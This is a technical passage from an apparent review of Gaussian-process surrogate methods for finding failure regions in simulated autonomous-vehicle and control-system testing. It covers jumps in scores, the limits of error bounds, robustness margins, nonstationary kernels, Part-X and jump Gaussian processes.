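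A score that jumps can skip the threshold. Betti and colleagues simulated a disk rolling over ground with two wells, varying the launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls, and recorded where the disk came to rest. It always stopped in one well or the other, so its final position took only discrete values. The threshold was the peak between the wells. No launch ended there, so the level set was empty, even though a clear boundary separated the launches that ended in one well from those that ended in the other.

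The predicted mean is still continuous, so it crosses the threshold somewhere, but where it crosses depends little on where the real edge is. If two runs 0.05 apart score 1 and −1, and the length-scale is 0.3, the mean crosses zero about halfway between them. A more severe failure shifts this predicted boundary even if the real edge has not moved. If the failing run scores −9 instead, the crossing is about a tenth of the way from the passing run to the failing one.

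More runs near the crossing will narrow the gap, so the effect need not ruin a search for a large failure region. In the disk experiment, a Gaussian-process search with the straddle rule did well early on. Its accuracy then levelled off, and it did not reach an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 runs, where 1 is a perfect match between the predicted and real regions. Betti and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate's difficulty resolving the jump.

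### What the error bounds assume

Mathematicians have proved that a Gaussian process's band contains the real response, under certain conditions. An influential version appeared in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, later made the bounds tight enough to calculate and use. They have the form

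|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ β s(x) for every scenario x

where f is the real response. In the 2021 version, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

β = B + R √( log det(K + λI) − 2 log δ )

Here R limits the size of the random noise, λ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the fit, and B is an upper limit on the norm of f. If the simulator has no randomness, R is zero, so β equals B.

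The norm comes from the kernel's function space, which mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different scenarios, along with the limits of such sums. The norm, written ‖f‖, is one number for each function, and it increases as the function gets taller or varies more sharply. It also limits how much two scores can differ:

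|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √( k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′) )

If the kernel is continuous, the square root shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x, so the difference between the scores must also shrink to zero. The kernel's function space therefore contains no function with a jump, and no value of B makes the bound valid for a response that jumps.

A function with a steep but continuous pocket can belong to the space, but only if its norm is large. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2024) gives the noise-free version of the bound, in which the error is at most ‖f‖ s(x). In the worked example, the score at the pocket's centre differs from its prediction by at least 1, so the norm must be at least 51 when s = 0.020 and at least about 700 when s = 0.0014, the four-run figure. A tester who multiplies s by 1.96 instead of by the norm therefore has no guarantee against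 such a response.

So the tester needs a trustworthy value of B, and nobody has a general way to get one. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review of these surrogates in control engineering, calls the problem largely unsolved and says it is unclear how to check a proposed value against data. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe examined methods that tune a controller on a real machine and try only settings the surrogate rates as safe. As far as they knew, all earlier implementations of the popular SafeOpt method had replaced the proven multiplier with a convenient constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. In their experiments, the real response left the band even in fairly easy cases, and too small a value of B led to significant safety violations.

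Their alternative for safety is a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how much the score can change per unit of distance. An engineer can sometimes derive this from physics. In the worked example, any L below 20 would rule out a failure between two runs that both score 1, because the score could not fall to zero within a distance of 0.05. This assumption is much easier to discuss with the vehicle's builders than a norm is. But a score that jumps has no finite L, so the method cannot rule out a failure caused by a switch between control modes.

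### Results for kernels that do not fit

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe proved that, for the squared-exponential kernel, the bounds still hold unchanged if the surrogate's length-scale is shorter than the response's own, though the band is wider than necessary. If the length-scale is too long, the proof no longer applies.

They tested both cases on 50 invented functions, drawing 10,000 sets of 50 noisy measurements from each. When the functions had a length-scale of 0.5 and the surrogate used 0.2, the band contained the whole function every time. With the two values swapped, 2 of the 50 functions left the band more often than the bound allows when the permitted rate was one in ten, and 13 did when it was one in 10,000.

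The result depended on how the functions were generated. None of those built in the usual way, as random sums of kernels, broke the bound too often. Excessive violations appeared only with a different construction, so a developer who checks a surrogate on functions made from similar kernels could miss the problem. All of these functions were smooth, with a length-scale only 2.5 times shorter than the surrogate's, which is a much milder mismatch than a jump.

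Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also derived a wider band for cases in which the surrogate's kernel differs from the right one by a known amount. This band contained every function in every repetition of the test. But its average width was about 95, while a function with norm 2, like the one they plotted, always stays between −2 and 2. A band this wide would not help a tester choose the next run.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, allowed the response to lie outside the kernel's function space altogether. They assumed only that some function in the space, within the norm limit, stays within a distance ε of the response at every point. After t runs, the multiplier then has to increase from β to

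β + ε √t / √λ

where λ is the noise variance used in the fit. This works well when ε is small, but a jump makes it large. A continuous curve cannot stay closer than half the jump's height to both sides, so for a drop from 1 to −1, ε is at least 1. With 100 runs and λ = 0.01, the multiplier increases by 100.

The enlarged band covers only the continuous approximation, so it must extend by another ε in each direction to cover the real response. Around a predicted score of 1, this wider band always reaches the failure threshold, no matter how many runs the tester makes nearby. The bound is valid, but the tester can never use it to rule out failure in a scenario with that predicted score.

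Bogunovic and Krause also designed a method that does not require the value of ε. It works in rounds, choosing scenarios by standard deviation alone and discarding, at the end of each round, those that look too poor to be the best. They prove a limit on the method's total shortfall over all runs compared with always choosing the best scenario. The method may discard the best scenario as long as it keeps one nearly as good. That is acceptable for tuning a machine, but in failure search the discarded scenario could lie in the failure pocket.

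Later work has mostly changed how the bounds are calculated. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, estimate how high and low the response is likely to go on unseen data without scaling the usual standard deviation. Their tightest bounds still depend on choosing a particular kernel. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) explains that some such assumption is hard to avoid because bounding the error is an ill-posed problem when nothing is known about the response.

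### Correct inference from the wrong prior

A defender of Gaussian processes can reply that the inference is correct, and that a misleading answer comes from a prior that describes the vehicle badly. If the response came from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.020 would be right. According to *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020), parameter fitting should likewise behave reasonably when the response is a plausible sample from the process.

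The reply is sound, but the prior is still not easy to repair, even by averaging over several length-scales instead of committing to one. Suppose the tester starts with even odds between length-scales of 0.3 and 0.05. After the eleven flat runs, the odds are about 6 × 10¹⁴ to 1 in favour of 0.3, so the average is practically the same as using 0.3 alone. For 0.05 to keep substantial weight after those runs, the tester would have to start with odds of a similar size in its favour.

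The calculation is so one-sided because, under a stationary kernel, the response varies either slowly everywhere or quickly everywhere, and eleven equal scores are very unlikely if it varies quickly. No length-scale describes the real response in the example, which is flat across 96% of the line and changes abruptly at the two edges of the pocket.

*On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) shows that, under the smoothness conditions it assumes, one way of setting the width of the band makes it reliable for a fixed response once there are enough runs. But how many runs are enough depends on the response itself, so a tester who does not know whether there is a pocket cannot tell whether the search has done enough runs.

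Until a run hits the pocket, the passing scores are equally consistent with a vehicle that has the pocket and one that doesn't. Any reason to suspect a pocket in the gap must come from elsewhere, such as a more informative measurement or knowledge of a fuel threshold in the software. A tester who reports a standard deviation of 0.020 should therefore also report the length-scale and state whether it was based on knowledge of the vehicle or fitted to runs that all passed.

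## The case for keeping a smooth surrogate and improving the score

As test conditions get harder, a vehicle usually comes close to failing before it fails. The smallest gap to the car ahead may shrink from 20 metres to 5, then to 1, before any run ends in a collision. A well-chosen continuous score reflects this decline, whereas the pass/fail verdict is "pass" for all three runs. Many engineers therefore keep the smooth surrogate and look for a better score to fit it to.

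### Margins and verdicts

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) uses the example of a car that must stay below a speed of 120 for 30 seconds. Suppose three runs reach top speeds of 80, 115 and 125. The verdicts are pass, pass and fail, so a search based on them has no reason to prefer the second run's conditions to the first's. If the score is 120 minus the top speed, the runs score 40, 5 and −5, and the search can move towards conditions like those of the second run.

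The Waymo experiment suggests that this approach works in realistic traffic. In the main search by Sinha and colleagues, the first batch of driving segments was chosen at random and had an average time to collision of 4.99. The adaptive search lowered the average to 1.49 by the third batch, compared with 5.86 when segments were still chosen at random. The failure threshold was 0.43. A real-valued score also lets a tester try several failure thresholds with the same fitted surrogate.

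### From a requirement to a signed margin

Most requirements are more complicated than a speed limit. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its robustness is a single number for a whole run, which software calculates from a few rules:

- "Speed below 120" has the margin 120 − speed.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's margin.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two margins, and "A or B" takes the larger.
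- "Always A" takes the smallest margin of A over the time interval, and "eventually A" takes the largest.

A positive result means that the run met the requirement, and a negative one means that it did not. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B". Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 metres whenever its battery is below 30%. With battery level b and altitude h, the margin at each moment is

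max(b − 0.3, 3 − h)

and the robustness of the flight is the smallest value this takes. At 10 metres the drone has a margin of 0.2 with half its battery left, and −0.05 with a quarter left.

Robustness also comes with a guarantee. If a run stays 5 units below the speed limit throughout, no change of less than 5 units in the recorded speeds can turn the pass into a failure. The guarantee covers only changes to the recorded run, and a small change to the scenario can still produce a very different run.

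### How the minimum hides a narrow dip

Suppose a vehicle has to keep its distance from an obstacle and also return with fuel to spare. In this invented example, the fuel margin is (x − 400)²/500 − 1 minutes, where x is the obstacle's position in metres:

| Obstacle position x | 50 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 450 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance margin (metres) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fuel margin (minutes) | 244 | 124 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 44 |
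| Minimum | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The vehicle runs out of fuel if the obstacle is within about 22 metres of the 400-metre position. All six runs pass, each with a minimum margin of 3. Because these scores are flat, a surrogate fitted to them has a long length-scale and high confidence. But the fuel margins fall as the obstacle approaches 400 metres from either side, and a parabola through them reaches −1 there.

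The minimum begins to follow the fuel margin only within about 45 metres of 400, and its slope changes abruptly at that point. Ghosh and colleagues point out that minimums and maximums can therefore break a Gaussian process's smoothness assumption even when every margin is smooth.

The units matter too. If the tester had recorded fuel in hours, the runs at 350 and 450 would have scored 0.07 and the dip would have been obvious. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. One of their examples is a car that must travel faster than 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 rpm. The engine's margin can be in the thousands while the speed's margin is in the tens, so one can completely mask the other. Peltomäki and Porres (2022) say in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* that rescaling the margins does not always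 solve the problem.

### One surrogate for each requirement

Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, fit a separate Gaussian process to the robustness of each sub-requirement. Each one gives a probability pᵢ(x) that scenario x meets requirement i. If the system has to meet both of two requirements, the chance of failure is

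1 − p₁(x) p₂(x)

The software spreads candidate scenarios over the space and picks one at random, with probability proportional to this chance. Multiplying the probabilities assumes the surrogates' errors are independent.

The example has one parameter, x, from 0 to 1, and two requirements. The robustness of the first curves gently and comes close to zero at x = 0 but stays above it. The robustness of the second is flat except for two narrow dips below zero, near 0.7 and 0.85. With a single Gaussian process fitted to the minimum of the two, the search kept sampling near x = 0, where a failure seemed likely, and needed 55.35 ± 45.10 runs. With a Gaussian process for each requirement, it needed 17.19 ± 7.71. A few runs were enough to model the gentle curve, so the rest could be used to look for the dips.

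The example is a little shaky. The formula printed for the gentle curve, x² + 1, is probably a misprint, because it never falls below 1. The dips are also fairly easy to hit: if the bell curves that form them have a height of 1, the failing scenarios cover about 10% of the line, and random testing would find one in about ten runs on average. Splitting the requirement moved the search away from a misleading near miss, but on these numbers it did no better than random testing.

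Silvetti and colleagues also tested a simulated automatic gearbox, with 50 searches per requirement. One requirement limits the car's speed to 75 for the first ten seconds if the engine stays below 4,000 rpm. Their method found a violation after 8.52 simulations on average, compared with 13.6 for a Gaussian-process search with another acquisition rule and 43.1 for the best of three methods without a surrogate. On an easier requirement, the two Gaussian-process searches needed similar numbers of simulations, 4.42 and 4.16 on average. Both used a kernel modelled on a neural network, which had worked better for the researchers than the squared-exponential kernel.

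Peltomäki and Porres provide better evidence about small pockets of failure. Their test problem has three parameters and three requirements, only one of which can fail. From their formula, the failures form a ball that covers about 0.07% of the space, so random testing would need about 1,400 runs on average to find one. With 80 runs per search, a single model of the minimum score found a failure in 16 of 50 searches, and separate models for each requirement found one in 39. Another version, which concentrated on whichever requirement had most often produced the lowest score, found one in 46.

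Peltomäki and Porres used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, but the reason for their success applies to both. The failing requirement's score slopes down towards the ball from every side, but taking the minimum of the three scores often hides that slope because one of the other two is lower. Peltomäki and Porres also summarise earlier work by Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, who used a separate Gaussian process for each requirement. In tests that included an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, the separate surrogates never performed worse than a single one, and they performed significantly better where the margins had different scales.

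Ghosh and colleagues combine the surrogates without assuming independence. For each margin they calculate a pessimistic prediction,

lᵢ(x) = mᵢ(x) − β sᵢ(x)

and put these predictions into the requirement's own formula. For the quadcopter at a single moment, this gives max(l₁, l₂). A minimum or maximum only chooses between values, so the result is a valid lower bound whenever the individual bounds are valid. The search runs the scenario with the lowest result. If even that is above zero, the method can declare the system safe, provided that each margin is as smooth as its kernel assumes.

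The same principle works outside testing. *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions* (2019) models the measured quantities, then applies the known formula that turns them into a score. In its experiments, this method matched the final results of standard methods with less than a quarter of the runs.

Other researchers keep a single score and smooth it. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) lists several smooth replacements for the minimum and maximum. A common one for two margins a and b is

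−(1/κ) log( exp(−κa) + exp(−κb) )

where a larger κ brings the result closer to the true minimum. This removes the kink but does little about masking. With κ = 1, the six runs in the table score 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 2.7, 2.7 and 3.0.

### Rougher kernels and more exploration

A tester can also make the surrogate less confident between runs. The Matérn kernels have a parameter, ν, that controls roughness. As *Online Parameter Estimation for Safety-Critical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2020) explains, they range from infinitely smooth functions to jagged random paths. For one parameter and ν = 3/2, the kernel is

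k(x, x′) = τ² (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

where r is the distance between the two scenarios. The table returns to the pocket midway between two passing runs, with the length-scale still at 0.3 and only those two runs in the calculation:

| Kernel | Standard deviation at the pocket | Distance from the mean to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.020 | 51 standard deviations |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.052 | 19 |
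| Matérn 3/2 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| Matérn 1/2 | 0.406 | 2.5 |

The rougher kernels give far less overconfident predictions, but even the roughest leaves the failure threshold outside the 95% band. Software that refits the length-scale can also undo the improvement, because Karvonen and Oates's result for flat scores covers Matérn kernels too.

The tester may need to limit the length-scale. A ceiling stops a series of passing runs from making it too long. With the squared-exponential kernel, a ceiling of 0.05 would leave enough uncertainty at the pocket that the straddle rule could select a test there. A floor stops the software from setting a very short length-scale after one surprising failure. The floor keeps the surrogate useful away from that failure, but makes it fit badly in any pocket much narrower than the floor.

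*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a paper on tuning robots safely, fixes the kernel's parameters before the first experiment. The ratio τ/ℓ then reflects a prior judgement about how quickly the score can change. Weaker assumptions require more runs, especially in missions with many parameters. Silvetti and colleagues suggested constraining the kernel's parameters to encourage exploration, but left this for future work.

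Another way to explore is to increase β in the acquisition rule's pessimistic prediction, which favours uncertain scenarios over those with low predicted scores. But with a standard deviation of 0.020 and a mean of 1, β would have to exceed 50 before the prediction fell below the failure threshold. With β that large, the rule mostly fills the largest gaps between tested scenarios, and the search loses much of its advantage over a space-filling design.

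### A smooth surrogate that located a safety boundary

*Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tests a simulated automated car travelling between two human-driven cars when the car in front brakes suddenly. It varies the front car's deceleration, the gap behind that car and the initial speed of all three cars. Each has 40 values, which makes 64,000 scenarios. The score is the shortest time to collision between any two neighbouring cars.

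Their surrogate was a small neural network. They divided the scenario space into 64 blocks and ran 640 scenarios spread equally among them. They then ran three more batches of 640, with more runs in blocks where the surrogate's error was large or the scores varied widely. After 2,560 runs, or 4% of the scenarios, more data brought little improvement. The researchers then started a search from 640 random scenarios, followed the surrogate's slope downhill, recorded where the predicted time to collision reached zero, and fitted a smooth surface through those points.

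When checked against simulations of the full set of scenarios, the fitted surface correctly identified 97.42% of the collisions and wrongly flagged only 0.29% of the safe scenarios. This is a strong result, but the problem suits a smooth surrogate because the car's controller calculates its acceleration from one formula and responds immediately when the gap gets too small. The surface also gives a single critical speed for each combination of braking and gap, so it could not represent an isolated pocket of failures below that speed.

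Wang and colleagues also tested a controller that switches between four driving regimes. It was safe in fewer scenarios, apparently because it stayed in its "following" or "approaching" regime until both the gap and the speed difference had passed their emergency thresholds. They reported no detection or false-alarm rates for this controller, although it would have been the harder test. They acknowledged that a downhill search can get stuck at a low point that is not dangerous.

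### Where a better score runs out

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) attributes the roughness of robustness scores to the complexity of the simulated system as well as to nested minimums and maximums. Splitting a requirement deals only with the minimums and maximums that join its parts. In the earlier fuel example, the score jumps because the vehicle turns for home, and splitting cannot remove the jump because there is only one requirement.

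A tester can sometimes find a smoother quantity that causes the jump in the score. The fuel estimate that triggers the return changes gradually as the obstacle moves, so a surrogate fitted to it could predict where the switch happens. But the tester needs access to that estimate and a reason to think it matters.

A better score can also help smooth surrogates predict a pocket of failures whose surroundings score well. Suppose a vehicle fails only when four independent conditions hold at once, and each holds in a tenth of the scenario space. In 100 random runs, about ten will meet each condition. If the tester can measure how far each run is from meeting each condition, four surrogates could separately learn where the conditions hold and predict failure where all four do, even without a single run in the pocket.

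An ordinary requirement does not list those conditions. It may only require the vehicle to stay out of a no-go area, and the vehicle may stay well clear whenever any of the four is missing. The margin is then large up to the edge of the pocket, so the search has no slope to follow. Similarly, a score based on the Watchkeeper's flight path would probably have shown a safe margin on most landing approaches. A more useful score would have measured how close a gust came to triggering the touchdown logic while the drone was still in the air, but a tester would have had to know about that logic to measure it.

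## The case for letting smoothness vary across the space

A tester who cannot find a better score can still keep the Gaussian process, with its predicted scores and standard deviations, but drop the assumption that the score varies equally fast everywhere. The uncertainty bands can then be wide near a jump without requiring extra runs where the score hardly changes.

Some methods let the length-scale change gradually from place to place. Others cut the scenario space into pieces and treat the scores on either side of a cut as unrelated.

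### A length-scale for each place

The Gibbs kernel, which Mark Gibbs derived in the 1990s, replaces the single length-scale ℓ with a function ℓ(x). For one parameter it is

k(x, x′) = τ² √( 2ℓ(x)ℓ(x′) / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²) ) exp( −(x − x′)² / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²) )

When both scenarios have the same length-scale, the square root equals 1 and the formula reduces to the squared-exponential kernel. Without the square root, the formula would not always be a valid kernel when ℓ(x) varies, and the surrogate could produce negative variances.

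In the earlier example, eleven runs on a line all scored 1 and missed a failure pocket between the runs at 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose ℓ(x) is 0.05 between 0.35 and 0.55, and 0.3 everywhere else. The standard deviation at the pocket's centre, calculated from the two nearest runs, is then 0.593, which is high enough for the straddle rule to select a run there. Midway between the runs at 0.8 and 0.9, it is only 0.020. To keep the runs equally dense relative to the length-scale, the tester needs about twice as many as with ℓ = 0.3 throughout, whereas ℓ = 0.05 throughout would require six times as many.

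This saving depends on knowing where ℓ(x) should be short. Software usually has to learn ℓ(x) from the scores, for example by modelling its logarithm as a second Gaussian process, and this takes more runs than estimating a single constant ℓ.

A gradually changing ℓ(x) also leaves the surrogate continuous. The correlation between two scenarios rises to 1 as they approach each other, even if a jump separates them. An abrupt switch in ℓ(x) helps only partly. If ℓ(x) drops from 0.3 to 0.05, two scenarios just either side of the switch still have a correlation of 0.57. Adjetey and She (2025) object to such kernels for the same reason in *Mind the Jumps*, arguing that some correlation remains near a boundary, so scores on one side still influence predictions on the other.

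Input warping has a similar effect. The software stretches the scenario space with a function w and then applies an ordinary kernel, k(w(x), w(x′)). If w stretches the segment from 0.35 to 0.55 sixfold, the runs at 0.4 and 0.5 are 0.6 apart instead of 0.1, which is two length-scales at ℓ = 0.3. A simple warp stretches each parameter separately, so it widens a band across the whole scenario space, including places where there is no break. In *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) consider smooth warps often better than hard partitions, but expect them to struggle with true jumps.

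A deep Gaussian process learns the warp. One layer of Gaussian processes turns the scenario into new coordinates, and the next layer predicts the score from them. These coordinates can mix several parameters, so they can follow a slanted or curved break. However, a deep Gaussian process has no exact formula for the mean and standard deviation of its predictions, so the software has to approximate them, which takes more computing.

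### Cutting the space into boxes

In 2008 Robert Gramacy and Herbert Lee introduced the treed Gaussian process, which divides the scenario space with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the obstacle stands east of 500 metres. If it does, the next might be whether the transmission window is shorter than ten minutes. Each final box has its own stationary Gaussian process, so a jump at the edge of a box does not affect the length-scale inside it. Many trees of questions may fit the same runs about equally well, so the software samples many of them and averages their predictions.

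Each question concerns one parameter, so every cut runs parallel to an axis. This suits a rule with a fixed limit on one parameter, such as a transmission deadline. But a fuel rule depends on the obstacle's position, the current and the battery together, so its boundary is usually slanted or curved, and the tree must approximate it with a staircase.

If a boundary runs diagonally across a square, cutting the square into 25 columns and splitting each column once leaves 1% of the area on the wrong side. This creates 50 boxes, and if each box needs ten runs for its own fit, the tester needs 500 runs. Park (2021), in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*, criticises tree methods because they can produce many small boxes with very few runs in each, and because sampling the trees takes a lot of computation.

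### How Part-X searches box by box

A treed Gaussian process describes a response, but does not itself decide which scenario to run next. Part-X, by Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, combines the boxes with a search for failures. The team came mainly from Arizona State University, with a co-author at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and the US defence research agency DARPA funded the work. The score is a robustness value, so a run fails when it falls below zero. The search starts with one box that covers the whole scenario space and repeats this cycle:

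1. In every box without a label, the software adds spread-out runs until the box has a minimum number. It fits a Gaussian process to that box alone.
2. It adds further runs one at a time, where it expects the greatest improvement on the lowest score in the box so far.
3. It samples the surrogate at many points to estimate the lowest value of m(x) − 1.96 s(x) in the box and the highest value of m(x) + 1.96 s(x).
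4. If the lowest value is above zero, the box gets the label "satisfying". If the highest is below zero, it gets the label "violating". Otherwise the software picks a parameter at random and cuts the box in half across it.
5. The labelled boxes share a fixed number of extra runs, in proportion to their average predicted chance of failure. If new scores contradict a label, the software removes it and cuts the box again.

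The search ends when the runs are used up, or when every remaining box has a label or has reached a minimum size.

In Part-X, Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the scenario space divides into regions within which the score is smooth, but they allow jumps between regions and do not need to know where those jumps are. The software keeps halving any box that contains both passing and failing runs, because it cannot label the whole box as either. Boxes away from the jump keep their own, longer length-scales.

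Step 5 is meant to correct wrong labels, but it depends on the same surrogate that produced them. In the worked example with ℓ = 0.3, the surrogate's band never falls far below 1, so the whole line is labelled "satisfying" as soon as the eleven runs are complete. The predicted chance of failure is then practically zero, so the line gets almost none of the extra runs if any other box looks less certain. Near the end of the search, Part-X distributes leftover runs by volume, which gives it another chance to find a failure in a box like this.

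The method also comes with a bound on its mistakes. With n runs in a box, the wrongly classified share of that box is, with probability at least 1 − α, no more than

( ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1 ) / n

where P is a probability taken from the surrogate. Even if the first term were zero, ruling out a pocket that covers 0.01% of a box, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 300,000 runs in that box. The proof also treats the kernel's parameters as known, although a length-scale fitted to passing runs is a major source of false confidence.

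### Part-X on test functions and an F-16

Pedrielli and colleagues first tried Part-X on three standard test functions with two parameters, in 50 searches of up to 5,000 runs each. They compared its estimate of the failing area with one from random sampling:

| Function | Total area | Part-X estimate | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 1.628 | 1.626 |
| Goldstein–Price | 4 | 0.304 | 0.302 |
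| Himmelblau | 100 | 17.67 | 17.03 |

The estimates come from the Gaussian processes inside the boxes. The boxes are cruder. On the Goldstein–Price function, the boxes labelled "violating" or left unlabelled covered an area of 1.18, nearly four times the failing area. Himmelblau's function is a useful test because its failures form separate regions. But all three functions are smooth polynomials, and their failures cover between 8% and 41% of the space, so the experiment doesn't test jumps or small pockets of failure.

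The F-16 benchmark is closer to a real search. A simplified ground-collision avoidance system has to pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Its equations have several pieces, with 16 continuous variables. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the score was its lowest altitude during the first 15 seconds. At each starting altitude, the researchers ran 50 Part-X searches with a budget of 5,000 runs each, and compared them with random sampling, which used 250,000 runs in total:

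| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a failure | Random batches that found a failure | Lowest score found by Part-X (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −38.46 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 11.62 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 61.68 |

Part-X clearly did better than random sampling when failures were rare. Its estimates were also cautious where it found no failures. At 2,338.5 feet it still estimated a small failing volume, with an interval that included zero. This is reasonable, since the closest run cleared the ground by less than an inch. At 2,350 feet the estimate was far smaller but not zero, and at 2,400 feet it was zero.

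But the last column also suggests that these failures lie near other low scores. The lowest score rises by almost exactly one foot for each extra foot of starting altitude, so starting higher seems to add the same amount to every score. Pedrielli and colleagues report a failing volume of 0.000687 at 2,300 feet. The three ranges of angles have a volume of about 0.0129 cubic radians, so if the reported figure uses those units, about 5% of scenarios failed. At 2,338.4 feet, those same scenarios would nearly all pass, but by less than 39 feet. The tiny failure region would then lie inside a much larger region of near misses, where a smooth surrogate can follow the falling scores toward the failures. It could not do this if the scenarios around the failures scored well.

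Dividing the space into boxes also takes many more runs as the number of parameters grows. Halving every parameter's range once produces 64 boxes for six parameters, and 262,144 for the 18 parameters of Mullins's large underwater mission. At the 30 initial runs per box used for the F-16, six parameters would require 1,920 runs and 18 would require nearly 8 million. Part-X avoids some of these runs by not cutting boxes it has already labelled, but Pedrielli and colleagues left its performance with more parameters for future work.

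### Using only the runs on one side of a break

A jump Gaussian process avoids drawing a map of the whole space. Park's version builds a separate small model for each scenario whose score it has to predict:

1. The software takes the nearest completed runs, between 25 and 50 in the tests.
2. It draws a straight line through this neighbourhood, or a flat plane if there are more than two parameters, and sorts the runs into two sides.
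3. It sets the covariance between the two sides to zero, so only runs on the scenario's own side affect the prediction.
4. It also fits a model to the same runs without a line, and keeps whichever of the two makes the observed scores more probable.

The software chooses the line and the kernel's parameters together by maximum likelihood. Each scenario gets its own line, which can lie at any angle, so the method can follow a slanted or gently curved boundary without approximating it by a staircase of boxes.

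Park tested the jump process on four invented functions with two parameters, using 500 noisy runs for each. For scenarios within 0.05 of a boundary, on a square with sides of 1, its average error was about half that of the same kind of local model without a line. Errors relative to the predicted standard deviation were similar for the two methods but varied more from trial to trial with the jump process, so its uncertainty estimates were no more reliable.

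The method was less accurate around a sharp corner and in a narrow strip between two regions, because one straight line could not separate the runs correctly. A small pocket of failures combines these difficulties, since passing scenarios surround it. With 500 runs spread evenly over the square, the nearest 25 lie within about 0.13 of the scenario. A pocket much narrower than this fits inside the neighbourhood, and no straight line can separate it from the passing runs. Park suggests using a curved boundary or a smaller neighbourhood, although using fewer runs makes the prediction less certain.

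Neighbourhoods also get wider as the number of parameters grows. With 500 runs and six parameters, a box holding 25 runs has to span about 61% of every parameter's range. Runs that far apart may have unrelated outcomes even if no jump separates them.

Adjetey and She keep the local neighbourhood but replace the line with a test for outliers. Their robust local Gaussian process predicts

m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ − γ)

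where γ is a column with one adjustment per neighbouring run. Most of its entries must be zero. A non-zero entry absorbs the amount by which a run disagrees with its neighbours, so a few runs from across the boundary no longer distort the prediction. By default, the method decides how many runs it may adjust by counting the scores that lie far from the neighbourhood's median.

This worked well in a test near a complicated boundary. Allowing adjustments to 30% of the neighbours instead of 10% cut the prediction error from 2.85 to 0.35, and the default rule reduced it to 0.31. The method needs no assumption about the boundary's shape, and Adjetey and She report that a prediction takes about half a second even with hundreds of parameters.

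In failure search, though, the method could remove the evidence the tester wants. Suppose one run fails in a small pocket of failures, and its 24 nearest neighbours all pass with similar scores, making the failing run an outlier. When the surrogate predicts the result of another scenario in the pocket, it can adjust the failing score and wrongly predict a pass. To avoid missing such failures, a tester would have to treat every adjusted run as a reason for more testing, or turn off the adjustment for failures.

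### Clustering the runs first

Another approach starts by sorting the completed runs into groups that seem to follow different rules. Maliki Moustapha and Bruno Sudret proposed a method of this kind in 2022, which works in three stages:

1. A clustering algorithm groups the runs.
2. A classifier, such as a support vector machine, learns which scenarios belong to which cluster.
3. The software fits one Gaussian process to each cluster. For a new scenario, the classifier chooses the process that makes the prediction, or weights several of them.

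The classifier's boundary can be slanted or curved, so a cluster need not be a box. Each process also uses every run in its cluster, including distant ones, whereas a jump process fits each neighbourhood separately. But if the classifier picks the wrong cluster, that cluster's process may give a wrong score with a small standard deviation. Weighting the processes by the classifier's probabilities makes this less likely near a boundary where those probabilities show uncertainty, but does not help where the classifier gives a high probability to the wrong cluster.

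Flowers and colleagues use a single Gaussian process instead of one per cluster. They split the scenarios into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group by score alone, then train a classifier to predict the probability p(x) that a scenario x belongs to a given group. The Gaussian process takes p(x) as an extra input. Two scenarios that are close together but on opposite sides of a break might have values of 0.05 and 0.95, so the kernel treats them as far apart.

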